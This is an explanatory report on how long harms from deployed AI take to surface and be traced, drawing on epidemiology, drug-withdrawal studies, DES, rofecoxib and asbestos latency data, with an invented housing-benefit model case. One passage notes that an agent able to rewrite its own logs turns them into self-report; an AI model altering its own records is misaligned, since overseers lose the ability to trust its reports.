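# How long delayed harms from deployed AI take to surface and be attributed

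## What delay means, and what a trace is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise patients, keep lonely people company, write software and help officials decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment. When one causes harm, it is sometimes obvious the same day. But the harm can also surface months or years later, or consist of a few extra cases of something already common, such as debt or depression. In either case, the people harmed have little reason to suspect an AI system. Doctors and factory inspectors faced both problems long ago with medicines and industrial dusts, and much of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from epidemiology, the study of patterns of illness in populations.

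Explaining such a harm afterwards requires records, which may no longer exist if people take years to notice the harm.

Many traces of Capture, a British accounting program with no AI in it, have not survived. Some Post Office branches used Capture between 1992 and 2000, according to the UK government's *Apply to the Capture Redress Scheme*. People who managed those branches have blamed it for shortfalls in their accounts, some of which led to criminal convictions. The government's December 2024 compensation announcement, *Capture victims to receive redress*, listed among the obstacles lost or destroyed evidence, at least 19 versions of the program and an uncertain number of users. The commission that reviews the convictions now accepts that Capture could have caused shortfalls. But former branch managers must still find evidence that they used it, Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture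 appeals slowed by poor records*.

### Four stages

An invented case helps to separate the parts of such a delay. On 1 March 2027 a regional agency starts to screen claims for housing benefit with a model. The model scores each claim, and caseworkers refuse most of those with low scores. The model wrongly treats income that varies from month to month as a sign of false reporting. On 10 September 2027 it gives a low score to a care worker with irregular shifts, and a caseworker refuses her claim. She borrows to pay the rent, falls behind, and loses her home in May 2029. The delayed harm is the eviction, since she knew about the refusal at once. Other claimants had begun to lose their homes in January 2028.

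In November 2031 an analyst at a housing charity notices that evictions have risen faster among people with irregular earnings than among other tenants. Rents have also gone up, and the agency has changed its rules twice, so the cause stays in dispute until a public inquiry identifies the model as the cause in February 2034. The agency withdraws the model that October and opens a compensation scheme.

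| Stage | Runs from | Runs to | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | a person's first exposure | recognition of the harm in that person | September 2027 to May 2029: 20 months |
| Detection lag | the first harmed people | a signal in the population | January 2028 to November 2031: 46 months |
| Attribution lag | the signal | general acceptance of the cause | November 2031 to February 2034: 27 months |
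| Response lag | the accepted cause | withdrawal, warning or redress | February to October 2034: 8 months |

A signal is evidence of a possible link between an exposure and an outcome, strong enough to justify investigation but usually well short of proof. The stages can overlap because latency is measured for one person and the three lags are measured for a population. For example, the care worker still had her home when the detection lag began. Better statistics could have produced the signal years earlier without changing her latency.

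Seven years and one month pass between her refusal and the compensation scheme. The European Union's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An agency that kept logs only that long would delete her logs in March 2028, 14 months before the eviction and 44 months before anyone saw a pattern.

"Exposure" to AI includes more than using it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure comes from choosing to use an AI tool. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions and shared information whether or not they use AI themselves, so the care worker could have been exposed without ever opening a chatbot.

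### Delayed harm and diffuse harm

Delayed harm becomes recognisable in the affected person months or years after the exposure that caused it. Diffuse harm is a small rise in the risk of an already common outcome, spread over many people. Suppose the agency's model processes 50,000 people with irregular earnings, of whom 40 in every 1,000 would have lost their homes anyway (the background rate), and the fault raises that figure to 44. Of the resulting 2,200 evictions, 200 are due to the model, but nothing in any single file distinguishes them from the rest.

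That harm is both delayed and diffuse, but a harm can be one without the other, or neither. If a model wrongly marks a dozen people as dead in a pension register and they find out when they retire ten years later, the harm is delayed but not diffuse, since an outcome that odd sends people looking for a cause. If a navigation app steers slightly more drivers through a bad junction, it adds to the minor collisions there the same week, and the harm is diffuse but not delayed. If an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, deletes a firm's customer database, the firm knows within the hour, and the harm is neither delayed nor diffuse.

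Public collections of AI incidents tend to miss harms that build up over time. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) took its cases from two databases that define an incident as a single event, and acknowledges that such harms are unlikely to appear in them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble are probably undercounted for much the same reason. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues, using the example of chatbots and self-harm, that some harms are too diffuse or too private for anyone to report. Finding them takes population surveys and data from providers. The small number of delayed harms in an incident database is therefore weak evidence that such harms are rare.

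### What "latency" measures

Different fields use "latency" for different intervals. The glossary of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines *latent period (latency)* as either the delay between exposure to a harmful substance and the appearance of its effects, or the period between the start of a disease and its detection. *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* recommends a third meaning, the time until an infected person can infect others.

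In 1981, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman divided the delay between a cause and the detection of a disease into two periods. His induction period runs from the action of the cause to the start of the disease, and his latent period runs from the start of the disease to its detection. He called their sum the empirical induction period. In practice, researchers can rarely observe when a disease begins. The US National Academies' *Evaluation of Latent and Presumptive Periods*, which studied respiratory cancer in veterans exposed to herbicides in Vietnam, therefore used "latent period" for the whole time from first exposure to the appearance of disease. Here, latency means the time from first exposure to the recognition of any harm. Latency in this sense depends both on how fast the harm develops and on how quickly people notice it. The National Academies report notes that access to care and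 the quality of screening affect when a disease is detected.

Rothman added that no disease has a long or short induction period in itself, only in relation to a particular cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of a person whose balance is permanently disturbed by a head injury and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice both caused the fracture, but it came many years after the first and immediately after the second. The care worker's eviction likewise came 20 months after the refusal and perhaps a few weeks after her last missed payment, so an investigator who looks only for recent causes will find the missed payment but not the refusal.

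A wrong guess about the delay also distorts statistics. Suppose an analyst assumes that a refusal can lead to eviction only within a year. The analyst then counts evictions at 20 months as unrelated to the model, which makes the comparison group look worse than it should and shrinks the measured effect towards zero. Rothman's remedy was to repeat the analysis under several assumed delays, which can recover the undiluted effect and yields an estimate of the most common delay.

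### Why delays have long tails

The same exposure harms different people after different lengths of time, so a single number describes latency badly. The latency distribution describes how these times vary among everyone who is eventually harmed. Half of these people have a latency no longer than the median, and 90% have one no longer than the 90th percentile. The interquartile range, from the 25th percentile to the 75th, covers the middle half.

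In most known cases, delays extend much further above the most common value than below it. *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods* (Ottino-Loffler, Scott and Strogatz, 2017) describes a 1914 church dinner in Hanford, California, where 93 people caught typhoid from contaminated spaghetti. Symptoms took between 3 and 29 days to appear, and the most common delay was 6 days.

Philip Sartwell found a regularity in such data, which he published in *The Distribution of Incubation Periods of Infectious Disease* (1950). If one plots the logarithm of the delay instead of the delay itself, the lopsided curve turns into something close to the ordinary bell curve. Statisticians call a quantity with this property lognormal. Two numbers describe it: the median *m* and what Sartwell called the dispersion factor *d*, the antilogarithm of the standard deviation of the logged delays. Any percentile is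 then

*m* × *d*^*z*

where *z* is the matching point on the standard bell curve: −0.67 for the 25th percentile, 0.67 for the 75th, 1.64 for the 95th and 2.33 for the 99th. Sartwell's medians ran from 2.3 hours for bacterial food poisoning to 105 days for a form of hepatitis, yet in all but one of his series the dispersion factor lay between 1.14 and 1.58. Slow diseases were about as variable as fast ones, in proportion to their length.

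If we assume that the benefit model's median delay is the care worker's 20 months and its dispersion factor is 2, which is larger than nearly all of Sartwell's, the middle half of the eventual evictions come between about 13 and 32 months after the refusal. One in twenty takes more than five years, and one in a hundred takes more than eight. The slow cases raise the mean to about 25 months.

It is still unclear why this shape turns up so often. The older explanation is that people differ in the dose they receive or in how fast a pathogen grows in them. But in one experiment that Sartwell reanalysed, researchers had injected identical doses of one polio strain into the brains of hundreds of monkeys, and the delays were still roughly lognormal. Ottino-Loffler and colleagues propose a model in which chance alone can produce a similar shape. Invading cells replace others at random, so when few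 healthy cells remain, most replacements land on cells already taken and the invasion slows. The model predicts a slightly different curve, the Gumbel, which they find hard to distinguish from a lognormal in real data.

Delays for some cancers, which last years, also fit a lognormal distribution. Delays for evictions might not, because courts and benefit offices work to fixed dates, which could bunch the delays in ways no smooth curve captures. The lognormal is therefore only a reasonable starting assumption for AI.

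### What each kind of trace can prove

A trace is any surviving record that someone can use to establish how an AI system behaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators of a single incident would want: activity logs, documentation and change logs, configuration settings, access to the model, and details of the tools it used. For a harm spread over years and many people, exposure records and outcome records also matter.

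Conversation and action logs record a system's inputs and outputs. They are the best evidence of what happened in one case, such as the care worker's score and the data behind it, but they can omit the facts needed to settle a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may prove that an agent sent a message but not show whose request authorised the recipient. A legal duty to log does not guarantee useful content either. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the AI Act prescribes no minimum content for the logs of the high-risk uses it lists, except for remote biometric identification. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that a log amounts to self-report if the agent can rewrite it.

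Version and configuration records establish which system a person encountered, which a product name alone cannot do. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the Chinese company DeepSeek served ten documented releases in nineteen months under the single name deepseek-chat. None of the seven providers examined in the paper disclosed which dated version its consumer chatbot was running. Outsiders can sometimes detect a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sent tiny hourly requests to 189 model services for more than four months and flagged 37 likely changes at 29 of them. The method cannot identify what changed.

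An exposure record is far smaller than a full log. It lists who encountered which version, when and how much, but leaves out the content. It cannot show what the system did to anyone, but it lets an analyst count people and compare, for example, eviction rates between those the model scored and those it did not. The unscored group is easy to forget. Parikh and colleagues warn that platform logs contain only users, and liken relying on them to studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. The former Capture users lack an exposure record. Such a record also eases a conflict over privacy, because full logs expose the data of users and workers to people with no need to see it, a risk that *When Agents Act Unwatched* stresses.

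Saved model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, let investigators run an old model again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. An inquiry in 2033 that had the benefit model's weights could test it on a thousand pairs of claims that differ only in how regular the income is, and expose the fault without any old logs. This would show how the model tends to score such claims, but it would not prove what score the care worker received. That would also take her original data and the old settings, and even then the rerun might produce a different score. Many systems choose their words partly at random, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that results can also vary because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in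 a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic.

Outcome records, such as court files, hospital notes and death registers, prove that a harm occurred and when, and they supply the background rate. They are usually held by organizations unconnected to the AI developer and contain no reference to AI. From these records alone, the charity's analyst could see that evictions had risen but not what caused the rise. Matching them by name to exposure records could show whether the rise was concentrated among people the model had scored.

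### The launch clock and the exposure clock

A delay can be measured from the day a product is launched or from the day each person first encounters it. In the invented case, the product launches on 1 March 2027, and the analyst spots the rise in evictions 56 months later. For a claimant refused a week before the analyst spots it, the delay is only seven days. Studies of drug withdrawals tend to count from a drug's approval, and studies of occupational cancer from a worker's first contact with the substance, so their figures are not directly comparable.

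For AI, the launch date is the harder starting point to establish. Unlike a pill, which keeps its formula, deepseek-chat had ten arguable launch dates. A model's retirement date can be just as unclear. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud platform kept listing it for another 143 days.

The exposure clock is ambiguous when exposure goes on for years, as with smoking or using a companion chatbot. The National Academies committee says delay is usually counted from first exposure, although smoking for longer also adds to the risk. For the veterans, the committee instead needed the longest time after exposure ended at which a cancer could still be due to it. When exposure ended was also uncertain, because the dioxin in the herbicides stays in the body, with a half-life of about seven and a half years. A low score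 that stays on a claimant's file and feeds into later decisions would similarly prolong exposure.

A retention period starts when the system makes the trace, which is close to the time of exposure. Under a six-month rule, the agency in November 2031 has logs only for claims it has handled since May. If latencies follow the curve assumed above, the logs for nearly everyone already evicted because of the fault are gone. Of the people in the remaining logs who will eventually lose their homes because of it, fewer than one in twenty have lost them yet.

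## How long drug harms take to surface

Medicine has a much longer record of delayed harm than AI. Regulators publish the dates they approve and withdraw drugs, and doctors have described suspected side effects in journals for well over a century. Researchers can therefore work out how long a harmful drug was on sale before anyone reported the harm, and how long it stayed on sale afterwards.

### 462 withdrawn products

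For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson tried to find every prescription medicine that a regulator or manufacturer had withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected harm to patients. They searched the World Health Organization's list of banned and restricted products, regulators' websites in countries including Canada and Ghana, textbooks on side effects and the medical literature. They found 644 products and excluded 182, mainly herbal and over-the-counter remedies and drugs that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, they looked for the earliest published report of the reaction that led to the withdrawal and measured three intervals.

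| Interval | All 462 products: median years (middle half) | Launched after 1960: median years (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |

The first and third medians do not add up to the second because a different product can sit in the middle of each list.

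Each of these intervals covers more than one stage of delay. The time from launch to first report includes the wait until the first patients to be harmed took the drug, the latency of that harm, and the time a doctor needed to suspect the drug and publish. A first report is often too weak to count as a signal, so the time from report to withdrawal can include the last part of the detection lag as well as the attribution and response lags.

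The delays also vary widely. A quarter of the products left the market within six years of launch, and another quarter lasted 34 years or more. If the delays followed Sartwell's lognormal curve, that spread would correspond to a dispersion factor of about 3.6, more than twice the factor for nearly all the infections he studied. This is unsurprising, because the list mixes fast harms with slow ones and each delay includes the time that doctors, companies and officials took to act.

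For 330 of the 462 withdrawals (71%), the best evidence available beforehand came from case reports, which describe individual patients who fell ill after taking a drug. That share fell from 85% among withdrawn products launched in the 1950s to 64% among those launched in the 1990s. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 33 withdrawals. Case reports work best when a reaction is strange or sudden enough for one doctor to connect it with a drug. Liver damage, the most common reason for withdrawal, often fits that description.

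### Did regulators get faster?

Newer drugs drew their first reports of harm sooner, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall over the decades in the time from first report to withdrawal. An early first report also didn't predict quick action on that drug. They suggest that action could have lagged because causation is hard to prove and enforcement was inconsistent.

Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, regrouped the same data by launch date and reached the opposite conclusion. The median time from first report to withdrawal was 16 years for drugs launched before 1961, the year of the thalidomide disaster that led many countries to set up drug monitoring. It was 5 years for launches from 1961 to 1975, 2 years for 1976 to 1990, and 1 year for 1991 to 2013. The median time from launch to withdrawal fell from 37 years to 3 over the same four periods. Rawson also saw no reason why the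 time it takes to notice a reaction should predict the time it takes to act on it, since some reactions justify only a warning.

The start and end dates of the list exaggerate this improvement. A drug launched in 2005 could enter a list that closes in 2014 only if it was withdrawn within about nine years. This cutoff, called right truncation, makes recent delays look short. The search for withdrawals began in 1950, so a drug launched in 1900 could normally enter only if it had been on sale for at least 50 years. By Rawson's count, 23 of the products were on sale before 1900. Regulators may well have become faster, but a fair test would follow all the drugs launched in each period for the same number of years.

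Even reports of deaths often did not lead to quick withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier study, covered 95 drugs withdrawn after deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 took more than two years. Case reports again supplied the evidence for most withdrawals (83%).

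These intervals end at the first withdrawal anywhere in the world, and other countries could take much longer to withdraw the drug. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and elsewhere it stayed on sale with a changed label. Of the 462 products in the larger study, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Rawson points out that some of those 179 may never have been sold anywhere else.

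### Drugs followed from approval

A cohort study follows every drug approved in a given period, so it includes drugs with no known safety problems, which a study that works backward from withdrawals leaves out.

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, followed the 548 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual editions of a standard drug handbook for new black box warnings, which mark a drug's most serious risks. By 2000, 56 of the drugs (10%) had received such a warning or left the market for safety reasons.

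That share understates the risk, because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years. The Kaplan-Meier method corrects for this. For each year after launch, it takes the drugs that have been on sale that long without a new black box warning or withdrawal and calculates the share that get through the next year. Multiplying these shares gives the chance of lasting any number of years, even when few drugs have been on sale that long. By this method, a new drug had a 20% chance of a new black box warning or withdrawal within 25 years. Half of these changes came within seven years of launch.

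Lasser was also senior author of a later study, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), which covered approvals up to 2009. Half of the black box warnings in that study came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, and at least one drug was withdrawn after 30 years, according to PharmaTimes' *Safety fears over faster US drug approvals*. The seven-year figure isn't strictly comparable with the 12-year one because it includes withdrawals, which tend to come sooner. But some of the increase is probably due to the longer observation period, which gave slow harms more time to appear.

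The 2002 study by Lasser and colleagues also shows that the time from a drug's launch to a warning can reveal little about the harm itself. Six ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, received a warning against use in pregnancy. The study lists the delay as 11.7 years for captopril and 1.5 years for benazepril, but adding each drug's delay to its approval date puts all six warnings in January 1993. Doctors had learned one fact about the whole class, so the delays differed only because the drugs were launched at different times. An AI model released shortly before someone discovered a fault in its whole model family would likewise look like a case of quick detection.

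A later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted safety communications as well as black box warnings and withdrawals. At least one of these events occurred for 71 of the drugs (32%), but only three drugs were withdrawn. Events were nearly four times as frequent among psychiatric drugs as among others.

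*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) found that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 had been withdrawn by October 2013, though not all of them clearly for safety reasons. The longest delay was for synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment withdrawn over a cancer risk after 21 years. That withdrawal came on the last day of the study, and if the study had ended a day earlier, the longest delay would have been 16 years.

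| Study | Drugs followed | Event that stops the clock | Median years from approval (middle half, where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 US approvals, 1975–1999 | Withdrawal | 2 |
| Lexchin | 528 Canadian approvals, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 3.5 (1.9–7.9) |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 US approvals, 2001–2010 | First safety communication, black box warning or withdrawal | 4.2 (2.5–6.0) |
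| Lasser and colleagues | 548 US approvals, 1975–1999 | Black box warning or withdrawal | 7 |

Withdrawals come sooner than warnings in the US data, perhaps because the worst reactions are the easiest to see. US withdrawals also come far sooner than the ten-year median that Onakpoya and colleagues report for drugs launched after 1960, partly because their list includes older drugs, which had decades in which to be withdrawn.

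Closer attention seems to shorten the delay. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on preliminary evidence, 36 of which were later subject to a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. However, that study also counted ordinary additions to label warnings, which the others left out.

If an AI system received its first official warning after 2.2 years of use, and its operator kept logs for only the six months the AI Act requires, the logs from the first 20 months would be gone. If the warning came after 4.2 years, Downing's median, the logs from the first 3.7 years would be gone.

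### Diethylstilbestrol

None of these studies measures latency, because none records when individual patients first took the drug. Researchers can date exposure closely for diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the worst harm was to daughters who were in the womb at the time. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) puts the main period of US use at 1947 to 1971 and cites estimates that two to four million pregnant women received the drug.

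In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, published in April 1971, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in young women. They had seen it in eight patients aged 15 to 22 at a Boston hospital, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*, which quotes Herbst as saying that "none of us had heard of it in young people". The epidemiologist Richard Clapp recounts that one patient told her doctor her mother had taken DES during the pregnancy, and the doctors then asked the other patients. The evidence of exposure came from what families remembered, which often didn't include the manufacturer's name, so some US courts later divided liability by market share.

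Most of this delay was latency. Among the early recorded cases, the median age at diagnosis was 19 and the youngest patient was 7, according to *Clinical and pathological characteristics of cervical clear cell carcinoma*. Better surveillance in the 1950s would have found almost nothing, because hardly any of the daughters were old enough to develop the cancer. A patient who was 22 in 1971 had been exposed to the drug by 1949, and doctors had kept prescribing it since. Once cases appeared, eight were enough to link the cancer to the drug, because the background rate in young women was close to zero.

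Prescribing to pregnant women largely ended in the same year, so the attribution and response lags were short. But stopping the drug could not help those already exposed. A daughter born in 1971 reached the median age of diagnosis in 1990 and turns 55 in 2026.

Continued follow-up has kept extending the longest known delays. The oldest patient in the early records was 34. White and colleagues describe a later analysis that found a second, smaller peak in cases around age 42. They then used national cancer registries to compare women born from 1947 to 1971 with women born earlier. At ages 40 to 44, there were 135 cases in the later-born group, compared with 39 expected from the earlier group's rates. There was no excess at 55 to 59, but at 60 to 64 there were 112 cases compared with 62 expected. At 65 to 69 there were 64 compared with 45, a difference that could be due to chance.

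These comparisons probably understate the effect, because the registries do not record whose mothers took DES. White and colleagues therefore had to treat every woman born in those years as potentially exposed. *Prenatal diethylstilbestrol exposure and cancer risk in women* (Troisi, Hatch and colleagues, 2019) reported 27.6 times the expected rate of the cancer in a cohort with documented exposure, though based on only four cases. If that ratio is correct and 3% of the women born in those years had mothers who took the drug, the rate for the whole generation would be only 1.8 times the normal one, a dilution that exposure records would remove.

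Tracking people for so long is difficult. Researchers merged the existing American cohorts in 1992 and sent the sons and daughters questionnaires six times between 1994 and 2016, according to the Slone Epidemiology Center's *Follow-up of DES Exposed Cohorts*. Doctors reported fewer cases to the specialist registry for this cancer after a medical privacy law took effect in 2003, as many of the daughters were entering middle age.

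The cohorts were also needed to detect harms that no doctor could have recognised in a single patient. Slides from the US National Cancer Institute list twelve outcomes associated with exposure in the womb, including infertility, premature menopause and stillbirth. These three are common enough without DES that one more case would not make a doctor suspect the drug. The combined study compared 5,067 exposed daughters with 2,387 unexposed ones. Its results for the twelve outcomes appeared in 2011, forty years after the report on eight patients.

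Long follow-up can also find no sign of a suspected harm. *Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol* (Boekel and van Leeuwen, 2025) studied 12,249 exposed women in the Netherlands and 2,070 of their unexposed sisters, and found no increase in cancer overall or in breast cancer. Vaginal cancer remained more frequent even after the age of 50, although the Netherlands Cancer Institute's *No increased risk of breast cancer found in DES daughters* puts the risk between 50 and 65 at no more than one woman in a thousand. *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero* found no evidence of a raised cancer risk among the grandchildren of women who took the drug, but they are still relatively young, so it is too early to tell.

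### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks and strokes. Canada approved it on 25 October 1999 and issued the first serious safety warning on 19 April 2002. The drug left the Canadian market on 30 September 2004, four years and eleven months after approval (dates from Lexchin).

Outside a clinical trial, no Canadian could have taken rofecoxib for five years before it left the market, so any harm seen by then had surfaced in less than five years. Some users may have had heart attacks later, but enough of the harm came early for researchers to find it while the drug was still being sold. By contrast, none of the daughters in the early DES records had fallen ill within five years of exposure.

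The heart attacks caused by rofecoxib were harder to recognise as a drug harm than the cancer caused by DES. Heart attacks are common among people old enough to need regular painkillers, so a doctor treating one has little reason to suspect the painkiller, and eight cases at one hospital would have proved nothing. Rofecoxib is one of the few drugs in the 2015 study by Onakpoya and colleagues that were withdrawn on evidence from randomised trials or pooled analyses of trials. A trial can reveal a small rise in a common outcome because its comparison group shows how often the outcome occurs without the drug.

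Rofecoxib's first serious warning came 907 days after approval, and its withdrawal came another 895 days later. It was still the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada during 2003. Lexchin counted a drug's first serious warning whatever its subject, so the date may not be when regulators accepted the risk to the heart. Even so, biology did not cause the delay between the warning and the withdrawal. Earlier analysis and a faster decision could have shortened that delay, but neither could have made the DES cancers appear sooner.

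Measuring time from launch would not distinguish a drug like rofecoxib from one whose harm takes almost five years to develop. Researchers need exposure records to tell them apart.

### Harms that nobody connected

These delays cover only harms that were eventually traced to a drug. Doctors report only a small share of suspected reactions. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system. Regulators search such databases for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often. Reactions that resemble ordinary illness or begin long after treatment are the most likely to go unreported. The typical delay would probably be longer if it included such harms, some of which have still not been traced to a drug.

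Among weight-loss drugs, some types of harm took much longer to surface than others. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers 25 of these drugs. For heart damage, the first report came a median of 5.5 years after launch, and withdrawal followed about six months later. For abuse or dependence, the first report took 15 years and withdrawal another 7. Part of this gap may reflect when the drugs were launched, because all those with abuse problems were on sale by 1974, while some of those that damaged the heart arrived much later. But dependence also develops gradually and is easy to mistake for a personal failing. Among the drug harms in these studies, it is the closest to compulsive use of a companion chatbot.

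Harm from a chatbot would also be harder to investigate because the provider may have replaced the version that caused it. When captopril's pregnancy warning came after 11.7 years, doctors could still examine new patients taking the same drug. If a chatbot's provider released new versions as often as DeepSeek did, and a harm took 4.2 years to draw its first warning, investigators would have to work out which of about 26 releases caused it, and most of those would no longer be in service.

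## How long occupational diseases take to appear

Researchers who study industrial disease can usually find out when a person started the job, whereas drug studies rarely record when each patient first took the drug. Researchers can therefore measure the latency of industrial diseases directly, and they have followed some workforces for more than fifty years. The most extensive evidence is on asbestos, a fibrous mineral that shipyards, builders and factories used as insulation. Inhaled fibres can cause lung cancer, a scarring of the lungs called asbestosis, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Mesothelioma is very rare in people who were never exposed to asbestos, so doctors can usually attribute a case to it.

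### Asbestos

*Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma* (van der Bij, Koffijberg and colleagues, 2012) is a study of 1,353 patients who entered the Dutch compensation process for mesothelioma between 2005 and 2008. Most of the exposure dates came from the patients' own accounts. South Korea's relief scheme also covers people who lived near asbestos mines or factories. *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* (Huh, Chae and colleagues, 2022) uses the scheme's records to study mesothelioma and lung cancer. *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea* (So, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study asbestosis. The Korean researchers checked people's memories against old workplace and residence records.

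Two other studies cover places with heavy exposure. For *Malignant pleural mesothelioma in Italy*, Bianchi and Bianchi (2009) interviewed patients or their relatives in the shipbuilding districts of Trieste and Monfalcone. For *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, Berry, Reid and colleagues (2012) followed about 6,900 former employees of an asbestos mining company in Western Australia.

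| Study | Patients with a known latency | Disease | Mean latency in years (standard deviation, where given) | Shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bij and colleagues | 1,353 | Mesothelioma | 48 (9) | 19–78 |
| Bianchi and Bianchi | 552 | Mesothelioma | 48.2 | 13–73 |
| Berry and colleagues | 329 | Mesothelioma | 35.4 | 13–58 |
| Huh and colleagues | 923 | Mesothelioma | 33.7 (13.8) | 8–84 |
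| Huh and colleagues | 1,010 | Lung cancer | 40.1 (16.3) | 7–94 |
| So and colleagues | 1,110 | Asbestosis | 45.3 (14.4) or 46.3 (14.9), depending on grade | not given |

The Dutch median was 49 years, and one patient in five had a latency below 40 years. The Korean delays were shorter on average but more spread out. If the Korean mesothelioma delays follow a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean, or roughly 20 to 47 years.

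The same cancer therefore seems to take about 15 years longer to appear in the Netherlands than in Korea. Right truncation, which also made recent drug withdrawals look quick, probably explains much of that gap. Korea's asbestos use peaked in 1992, and many of its patients were first exposed in the 1970s. Someone first exposed in 1975 could not reach a latency of 49 years until 2024, three years after the Korean data end. In Trieste and Monfalcone, about 80% of the patients with a known date of first exposure were exposed before 1960.

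Average latency also rose between successive sets of claims to one Korean insurer. An, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *The characteristics of asbestos-related disease claims*, found a mean mesothelioma latency of 34.1 years in claims from 2011 to 2015, whereas an earlier study of claims up to 2007 had found 22.6 years. Both groups were small, with 39 and 19 approved cases respectively. But the average rose because the later claimants had had more time to fall ill, since the disease itself cannot have become that much slower in under a decade. Berry and colleagues expect their own average to keep rising for the same reason, as some workers from the Wittenoom mine, which closed in 1966, are still alive.

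The recorded delay also depends on the rules for who counts as a patient. The Korean insurer covers only workers, and its lung cancer patients had a mean age of 60 at diagnosis and a mean latency of 33.1 years. Lung cancer patients in the relief scheme had a mean latency of 40.1 years. Half of them had never worked with asbestos, and a third were 80 or older. For people who lived near a mine, latency is counted from when they moved there or when the mine opened, which can be in early childhood. Regular health screening in Korea also shortens the recorded delay, according to So and colleagues, because it catches disease earlier than in many other countries.

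Some apparent influences on latency mostly reflect how latency is calculated. Huh and colleagues report that each extra year of age at first exposure shortens latency by about one year. But latency is age at diagnosis minus age at first exposure, so among patients diagnosed at the same age, each extra year necessarily shortens it by one year.

### How the risk grows with time

An average taken from patients does not tell a healthy worker how much risk the next year brings. For that, researchers estimate the hazard, which is the rate at which people who have escaped the disease so far develop it or die of it. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, did this for 17,800 members of a North American insulation workers' union between 1967 and 1979. Among men who had started work between 1922 and 1946, the annual death rate from mesothelioma closely followed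 the formula

*b* × *t*^3.2

where *t* is the number of years since first exposure and *b* depends on the amount and type of fibre. With the value of *b* that fitted these men, about 0.6 in every 1,000 die of mesothelioma in the twentieth year, 2.3 in the thirtieth and nearly 6 in the fortieth. Doubling the time multiplies the rate by about nine. The exponent is less exact than it looks, since anything from 2.5 to 4 would have fitted the data adequately.

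The formula predicts too many deaths in the first 15 years. Peto and colleagues found that another version works better early on and equally well later:

*b* × (*t* − 10)^2

*Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* (Ross, 2016) divides responsibility among a patient's past exposures. It uses a model in which the risk from an exposure is zero for ten years and then grows with the square of the time beyond ten years. If a man falls ill in 2010, a year of exposure in 1970 counts four times as much as an equal year in 1985, because the times beyond ten years are 30 and 15 years, and 30 squared is four times 15 squared.

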